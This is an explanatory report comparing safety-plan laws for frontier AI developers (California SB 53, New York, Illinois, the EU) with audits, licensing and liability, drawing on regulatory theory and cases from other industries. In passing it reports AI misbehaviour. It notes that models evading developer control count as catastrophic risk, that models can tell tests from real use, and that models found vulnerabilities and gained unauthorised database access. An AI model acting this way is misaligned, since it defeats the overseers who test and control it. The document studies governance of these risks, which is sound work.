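# Safety plan laws for frontier AI developers, compared with audits, licensing and liability

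## Frontier AI developers, safety plans and the four ways to regulate them

Safety plan laws require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models to write a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, publish or file it, and follow it. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union expects a similar plan from developers under its AI Act. In each case the government lets the company decide most of the plan's content. Governments also have older tools for dangerous technologies. They can require independent audits, forbid a product until an official approves it, or let injured people sue afterwards.

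### Who the laws cover

The laws concern foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) identifies the most powerful of them by the amount of arithmetic used in their training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take a little under four months. Any company that has trained or started to train such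 a model is a frontier developer.

Only large frontier developers must write a safety plan. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models. The European Union sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. Its AI Office, which regulates these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or apply the rules to one below it.

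Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies meet both American tests, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Legislators use computing power as a proxy for danger partly because it is easy to administer. A developer can work out before training begins whether a model will exceed the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. But a small, specialised model might also be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Brookings also reports a concern that some companies will stay just below a threshold to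 avoid the duties.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about by one of these routes:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
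- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out many harms. A million small frauds would not qualify as a catastrophe, because the harm must come from a single incident. On a plain reading, a cyberattack closely directed by a human hacker does not qualify under the second route, however much damage it does. Harm from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form does not count either. Goodwin, a law firm, notes that the act does not address bias, misinformation or privacy. But the definition does include risks from a developer's own use and storage of a model, so a system that never reaches a customer can still pose a catastrophic risk. The European list is somewhat wider. According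 to METR, it includes cyber offence without the condition about human oversight, as well as harmful manipulation.

Some companies had set much higher thresholds for harm in their own plans. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary safety plan, defines harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

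### What a safety plan looks like

A typical plan consists mainly of conditional promises that if a model can do X, the company will first do Y. For example, if a model can give meaningful help to a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI promises to put strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. OpenAI calls this level of capability "High". A model reaches the level above, "Critical", if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

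OpenAI makes every judgement in this process. It chooses the threshold and runs or commissions the tests. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee.

Companies have found it harder than they expected to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own policy after two and a half years, reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the test results do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025 despite this uncertainty.

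In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on a model named Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the higher threshold in OpenAI's framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI then announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's promise under the framework did slow its work, but the company was able to rewrite that promise.

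### How a voluntary practice became law

Anthropic published the first plan of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs from that date to version 3.4, effective in July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic says this was part of its aim, as it hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that such policies would become industry standards or inform legislation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

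Governments first took up the idea as a pledge. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments contained no penalty, and a company could change its approach if it explained the change in public.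 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the UK government release and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill the same year. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models whose training took 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed the ability to switch those models off. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the bill would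 have required safety protocols before training could begin, yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large system, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. He still supported regulation. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe, but the law had to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do. A state working group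 of experts then produced a report on frontier AI policy.

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. The new act kept the 10^26 threshold, so it still sorts models by size, which the veto message had criticised. But it reduced developers' duties by dropping the shutdown requirement, the rules that applied before training and the yearly audits. It also extended the deadline for most incident reports to 15 days and replaced fines tied to computing cost with a cap of $1 million per violation. This suggests that the weight of the obligations mattered more to the bill's fate than the thresholds did. Goodwin attributes the veto to concern that requirements such as kill switches and audits would hold back the state's AI companies.

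Leading developers were already doing much of what survived in SB 53. The law made publishing frameworks a duty. In AGORA's copy of the findings, the legislature describes published frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" but says that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently.

Other states then restored some of what California had removed. New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a version that barred the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act became law that December, and amendments brought it close to SB 53, though it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and requires more detailed plans. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it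 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws. It also restores the yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one.

The European Union gets similar plans through a law and a voluntary code. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges developers of the largest models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 adds the written plan, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the part on safety and security. Meta declined to sign the Code and must show compliance by other means.

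*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these laws as a global convergence, with jurisdictions reaching similar conclusions independently. The laws have converged, but it is doubtful that they did so independently. California's legislature cited the companies' own frameworks, and GovAI likewise treats those frameworks as a foundation for the laws. The similarity between the laws is therefore weak evidence that safety plans are the best instrument, since legislators were largely working from the same frameworks.

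Some of these duties are not yet in force in December 2026. California's began on 1 January 2026. The European ones began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. New York's act and parts of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois requirements for a plan and an audit don't take effect until 1 January 2028. Companies have begun to write separate documents to address these laws. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the California and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis of its internal practice. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

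### The four approaches

A legislator who wants to reduce these risks has to decide whether the law should act before or after harm occurs, and who judges what is safe enough. The choices under each of the four approaches are as follows.

| Approach | When the law acts | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan mandate | Before harm | The company |
| Independent audit | Before harm | An auditor, if the audit covers the safety of the models themselves |
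| Licensing | Before harm | The state |
| Tort liability | After harm | A court |

Under a safety plan mandate, the developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards. The state can punish the developer for failing to follow its plan, without having to agree that the thresholds are right.

An audit brings in an independent party, whose power depends on what the law tells it to check. Illinois law requires the auditor to check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its plan. The audit does not cover whether the models are safe, as METR stresses, so the company will still decide what is safe enough. An auditor who could fail a model as too dangerous would have much more power.

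Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. None of the three state laws goes that far. Illinois will require a large frontier developer to have a disclosure statement on file before it operates a frontier model in the state, but this is registration, and the state does not rule on the model's safety. China's rules are closer to licensing. Zhang and colleagues describe rules from August 2023 that require providers of public-facing generative AI that can influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Those assessments mostly concern content, discrimination and reliability, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that China add requirements aimed at catastrophic risks.

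Tort liability leaves a developer free to act but can make it pay afterward for harm it causes to others. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a developer that caused the harm must pay however careful it was. The prospect of paying may make a company more cautious long before any lawsuit, but a court does not rule until someone has been harmed.

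A law can combine these approaches. SB 1047 would have combined safety plans with audits and lawsuits by the attorney general, and Illinois has combined plans with audits. SB 53 relies on safety plans and public disclosure, though its findings also use the language of negligence law, stating that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

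## Why a regulator would ask companies to write their own safety rules

A safety plan mandate leaves the company to decide what is safe enough. Governments have regulated meat packers, chemical plants and oil platforms this way for decades, usually because officials did not know enough about the work to write good rules for it. Scholars call this method management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when a government should prefer it to more familiar kinds of rule.

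### Planning, action and outcome

Coglianese and Lazer divide what a company does into three stages. It plans, it acts, and its actions affect other people. A law can apply at any of these stages.

- A technology-based rule applies to the action. It names the equipment a company must install or the steps it must follow.
- A performance-based rule applies to the outcome. It might limit workers' exposure to a chemical and leave the company to find a way of staying under the limit.
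- A management-based rule applies to the planning. The company must look for hazards in its own operations, decide how to control them and write the answer down. Many of these rules also require the company to carry out its plan.

For most of the twentieth century, federal meat inspectors in the United States checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to write safety plans under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each step. It then picks "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also specifies how often staff will check each point and what they will do if a reading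 breaches the limit. The government does not choose the points or the limits. A frontier AI safety plan has much the same parts, with dangerous capabilities as the hazards and model tests as the readings.

In this theory, whether a government should mandate planning depends on how similar and stable companies are, and on how cheaply the government can measure outcomes or something closely tied to them. If companies all use similar technology that changes little, officials can find one good solution and require it everywhere. If the government can measure either outcomes or a close substitute cheaply, it should set a target and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it. The case for mandated planning is strongest where companies differ or change too much for a technical rule and outcomes are too hard to measure for a target.

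In that situation the company usually knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong. But it may not look for hazards, because searching costs money and much of the benefit goes to other people. Mandated planning forces the company to pay for the search, and once it finds a problem, it may decide the problem is worth fixing anyway. Managers may also comply more readily with rules they wrote themselves.

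### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), most Western regulation of AI so far has taken this form, whether mandatory or voluntary. *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) defends the choice, arguing that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, and that rigid barriers would also cut off some of the benefits of using it in new ways.

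That argument is about AI in general, and the half of it that concerns variety across companies is weak for frontier developers. Variety is a serious obstacle when a regulator oversees thousands of companies. By Coglianese and Lazer's count, the federal rule on handling dangerous chemicals covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical plants to public wastewater works. Brookings put the number of large frontier developers at eight or fewer. A competent regulator could learn how each of them works and write suitable rules.

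A much better reason is that the technology changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the main source of progress shifted within months. Developers had mostly improved models by using more computing power in training, but by early 2025 they were also getting large gains by using more of it when a model answers a question. A detailed technical rule from 2023 would probably have concentrated on training. Even the companies have had trouble keeping up. OpenAI, for example, had to rewrite its framework in less than three years, and officials with less information would hardly have done better.

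Outcomes are also very hard to measure. The outcome SB 53 addresses is a catastrophe, so a regulator needs to act before there is one to measure. Regulators could instead test what a model can do, but Bommasani and colleagues call current testing methods "nascent and ad hoc", and found no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, so a test may understate the harm they could do. Anthropic's biology tests have also been inconclusive.

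But some parts of the problem look measurable. For example, a regulator could hire testers to try to get past a model's safeguards and set a maximum success rate. Coglianese and Lazer point out that governments can combine required plans with measurable limits, and that the Department of Agriculture added limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rule for meat. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California rule sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

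So the theory supports mandated planning for frontier AI fairly well, though more because the technology changes quickly than because the companies differ. That support is limited, because Coglianese and Lazer compare planning rules only with technical rules and performance targets. They mention liability in passing, as a tool that is sometimes inadequate on its own, and they treat government approval of plans as one way to run a planning rule. With only a handful of companies to supervise, a government could afford approval much more easily in AI than in most of the industries they studied.

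### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Timing gave California another reason to start with safety plans. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, took the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may cause harm before anyone has prepared.

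Waiting to address risks has gone badly before, as it did with internet security. The designers of the early internet built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and by the 1970s researchers were warning about computer security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, the weaknesses were built into its basic design and very hard to remove.

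The report's other cases concern companies that withheld evidence. Tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing doubt about whether smoking was harmful, even though their own research confirmed that it was. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but these companies also hold most of the evidence about their products. An index that scored 14 large developers on openness in 2024 gave them an average of 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduce those risks.

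A safety plan mandate addresses the dilemma by making companies produce evidence before the state decides which safeguards are right. Developers must write down their thresholds, tests and results, and the state can use this information to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. The paperwork falls on a few rich companies, so little is lost if the risks prove small. If the risks prove large, officials will at least know what those companies have been doing about them.

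The California report calls its approach "trust but verify". This means relying on developers' knowledge of their own models to identify risks and choose safeguards, while letting others check their claims through independent testing, whistleblower protections and incident reports. The report cites the tobacco case as one reason both are needed. Companies can distort the public's understanding even when evidence is available, so transparency without verification is often not enough.

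*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the act as an example of this approach. The two reports share a lead writer, Scott Singer, so the second is partly the designers' assessment of their own approach. It describes risks that were hypothetical until they were documented in the past year, when models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This changes the dilemma, because as evidence accumulates, a state has less need for a law that mainly produces evidence and finds it harder to justify not acting. The Carnegie report itself calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen independent assessment and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

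SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. The Carnegie report credits the approach with empowering government bodies to check companies' claims, but the act does not provide for routine inspections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California seems to recognise the gap. According to Moses, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend by mid-November whether and how to make independent verification mandatory.

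### Publishing a plan and filing it

A government can make a company publish its safety plan, or it can ask for a copy and keep it confidential. California's act requires publication, so the public can read the plan. The European Code of Practice requires its signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes.

Many kinds of reader can use a published plan. Investors can look for risks to their money, and companies that build products on a model can look for dangers they might inherit. Researchers can compare plans, and a gap in all of them may point to an unsolved technical problem. Rival developers can copy good ideas. Bommasani and colleagues generally favour publication because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm, and governments have few staff to look for it.

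Publication also puts pressure on a company even when no official acts. The best-known example is the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal programme that requires American factories to report publicly how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. But the inventory publishes quantities, which neighbours and newspapers can easily compare between factories and over time. A safety plan is mostly a set of intentions in the company's own terms, and only an expert can tell that one company's threshold is weaker than another's. The pressure on AI developers is therefore probably weaker.

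The main drawback of publishing is that companies will leave things out. Some omissions are legitimate, since details of how a company guards its models could help a thief. SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and explain why, and it must keep the full text for five years. The public therefore knows that something is missing but cannot judge whether the reason is good.

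A company can also avoid the problem by never writing the sensitive part down. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this incentive in the rules on disclosing training data. A developer may disclose too little and accept a small penalty, because full disclosure could bring copyright or privacy lawsuits. It could make the same calculation about its safety plan, since a frank description of a danger could become evidence in court if the danger materialises. American governments faced this problem with companies' internal environmental audits, and promised that they would generally not use those audits against the companies.

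A company can be franker in a plan it files confidentially with a regulator than in one it publishes. An official can read the unredacted text, ask questions and demand a better answer. But very few people then read the plan, and if they lack time or expertise, no one may review it properly. Coglianese and Lazer report that two of the Department of Agriculture's largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the food-safety plans they were responsible for. Confidentiality also removes outside pressure. Massachusetts treats factories' plans for reducing toxic chemicals as proprietary, so a factory's neighbours cannot see its plan or hold the factory to it.

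A government can use both methods by having the company publish a version of its plan and give the regulator the details. SB 53 does a little of this. Large developers must publish their plans and also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state keeps these summaries out of public records.

### What mandated planning achieved in other industries

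Research on these laws has lagged behind their use, as Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted. The most systematic evidence comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to develop goals and procedures for reducing the risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared factories in states with and without these laws, following just over 31,000 in total. She found that factories under planning laws cut their total toxic releases by more than the others did, and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place.

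This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, which can mislead badly. Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999 and credited its planning law with part of the fall. But many neighbouring states without comparable laws also did better than the national average. The remaining difficulty is that factories report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which examines similar planning laws, notes that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can check the figures. Bennear looked at whether factories under the laws reported fewer chemicals, which would be one sign of such an effect on reporting.

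In food safety, the plans were often bad, but the food seems to have become safer anyway. Coglianese and Lazer collected the early figures. Three years after the Food and Drug Administration introduced its seafood rule, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply. Its inspectors visited once a year and examined one product line, and about half the time that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they were trained to check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them. Forty-two plants had not completed the hazard analysis on which the rest of the plan depends.

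Over roughly the same period, the prevalence of *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from the seven bacteria that the government tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Perhaps even an incomplete plan made plants more careful. But these figures have no comparison group, and the meat rule also came with the limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so nobody can tell from these data whether the plans or the limits mattered more.

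The figures for chemical accidents are weaker evidence for company-written safety rules than they look. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators required companies to analyse each hazardous process and write procedures for running it safely. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the main rule dates from 1992 and a second one from 1996, so about half of that period came before either rule.

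Frontier AI laws are meant to prevent rare disasters, so the offshore oil industry is the closer comparison. In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and recommended that every operator write a "safety case", in which it identifies an installation's major hazards and argues, with evidence, that they are under control. Britain made safety cases compulsory in 1992, and operators could not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. No accident on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people, but disasters of that size were already rare, so this proves little about whether safety cases work. The government had also moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that promoted oil production,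 which may have helped as much as the safety cases did.

American rules for the Gulf of Mexico also required oil companies to write plans and get them officially approved. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in the country's history. BP's approved spill response plan listed walruses among the sensitive wildlife, although none live in the Gulf, and named as an expert a scientist who had died in 2005. At a congressional hearing that June, members showed that ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had nearly identical plans, some with the same mistakes.

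Both systems involved government approval, so approval alone cannot explain why the documents differed in quality. The British operator had to make an argument about one platform to a regulator that could refuse it permission to operate. The Gulf plans covered a whole region and were mostly standard text, and it is hard to believe that anyone at the agency read them closely. Journalists and congressional staff found the errors soon after they had a reason to look. This supports publishing plans, but public scrutiny may come too late, because most people have no reason to look until something has gone wrong.

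### When planning becomes ritual

The obvious objection is that companies will write an impressive document, file it, and carry on as before. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to work out when this objection applies.

A company first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*. It then learns what carrying out the plan would be worth to it, *M*, which can be a gain or a loss. The law sets an expected penalty (the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it) of *P*₁ for not planning and *P*₂ for planning but not following through. The company will follow through if *M* is greater than −*P*₂, meaning that any loss from carrying out the plan is smaller than the expected penalty. It will plan if *E*(*M*) − *C* is greater than −*P*₁, where *E*(*M*) is the value it expects from the plan before it learns *M*. Without penalties, this gives four situations.

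| Would the company plan anyway? | Would it then follow the plan anyway? | What the law must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Voluntary European environmental schemes |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Following the plan, with planning open to inspection | Companies whose environmental plans cost more than they expected |
| No | No | Both | Food safety |

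Massachusetts never required factories to follow their plans, but about 80% of the factories in one survey carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because those projects saved money. Planning is less likely to become an empty ritual when companies learn something useful from it.

Enforcing safety plans can discourage companies from looking for expensive safety measures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. The expected value is $100,000, and the company will plan if that costs less. Now suppose the law also enforces whatever is in the plan, and there is a 10% chance of discovering a measure that benefits only the public and costs the company $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company would rather not plan. If the law requires a plan anyway, the company has a reason to hide what it finds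 or promise very little. Punishing companies for breaking their promises can therefore lead them to make worse ones, unless someone also checks how good the promises are.

Frontier developers seem to fall mostly in the third row of the table. The leading ones wrote plans before any law required it, but following a plan can mean delaying a valuable model while rivals release theirs. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the mandate covers, takes in $1 million in less than a day. If a promised delay would cost $50 million, a $1 million fine is too small to make the company keep its promise, even if it is certain to be fined. Concern for its reputation or fear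 of a stricter law might still persuade it to delay.

Whether a plan has any substance also depends on how specific the state's instructions are. The Massachusetts rules asked for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, and an inspector can hardly prove that a company failed to make one. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents was more specific. It listed the phases of operation that a company's procedures must cover, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspection, which makes it easier to enforce. But if officials keep adding detail, they end up writing a technical rule and lose the flexibility that was the reason for asking companies to plan.

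The regulator also needs people who can tell a good plan from a bad one. The meat inspectors could not, although they were in the plant every day. AI regulators have far fewer plans to read, so they could examine each one closely if they can hire staff who understand the models. This may be difficult, because a government that knows too little to write its own rules will also find it hard to judge a company's. Independent measurements can partly make up for this lack of expertise, as the *Salmonella* tests did for meat, because a bad result shows that something is wrong even when the plan looks fine.

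None of this deals well with a hazard that only the company knows about. The regulator asks the company to write the plan because the company can see dangers that an inspector would miss, but those are also the dangers it can most easily leave out. One critic of the food-safety rules, cited by Coglianese and Lazer, warned that plants had little reason not to falsify their records unless the law protected employees who spoke up. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which helps when someone inside the company notices the danger and is willing to report it.

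## What the laws require a safety plan to say, and what companies have written

California's SB 53 sets out the planning duty in one section of the state's Business and Professions Code. A large frontier developer must write a plan, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it on its website. New York and Illinois copied most of that section almost word for word, so California's text covers most of what all three states require.

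### The duty under California's SB 53

The act calls a safety plan a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the plan must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

1. building national and international standards, and practices on which the industry agrees, into the plan;
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
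3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the plan, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) from theft and tampering;
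8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. organising itself so that staff carry out the plan;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

A developer must address every required topic, but it decides what to say about each. For example, it must set thresholds but can set them as high as it likes. It must also describe its approach to third-party assessment, and could probably comply by explaining that it rarely uses any. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, likewise says that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce the risks.

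The developer must review its plan at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material", and no official has to accept the justification.

Each new model brings a further duty. By the time a company releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer, large or small, has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A large frontier developer must also summarise:

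- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its plan;
- the results;
- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
- what else it did to follow the plan for this model.

A company can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

The act does not require a transparency report for a model that only the company uses, because it counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, and access given mainly for testing does not count. For models in internal use, a large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The act does not set how many assessments a company must make or how thorough they must be, so the state will learn only as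 much as the company's own plan commits the company to find out.

Finally, the act allows a company's plan to promise very little, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its plan. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by removing the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures and made the summaries of those assessments confidential. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups still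 opposed it, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

### How a published sentence becomes a legal duty

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, cites this as an example of a company not following through. SB 53, which would have made the promise enforceable, was not yet law. A large frontier developer that did the same in California today, after making the same commitment in its published plan, would break the law in two ways, by failing to comply with its own plan and by releasing a model without a transparency report. The attorney general could seek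 a penalty for either.

The same company, xAI, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a draft of its framework. Grok 4 scored above those thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. xAI dropped the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August 2025, a month after releasing the model. The order of events does not prove that xAI dropped them because of the test results.

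SB 53 would still allow a company to make such a change, though less quietly. Suppose a company promises in its plan not to release any model that scores above 60% on a certain hacking test until it has added a particular safeguard. A new model scores 70%. The company could add the safeguard, release the model anyway and risk a penalty, or delete the promise. If it deletes the promise on 2 March and releases the model on 3 March, it has until 1 April to publish the new plan and a justification for the change, so the public could still be reading the old promise for most of March.

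Other parts of the act make this harder to hide. The transparency report is due by 3 March and must summarise the test results. Leaving the old promise on the website might count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The act also does not specify whether the old plan binds the company until the new one appears. But once the company has published the change and given an honest reason, even a poor one, the act requires nothing more of it.

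Requiring companies to give any reason for changes improves on the voluntary system. The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them.

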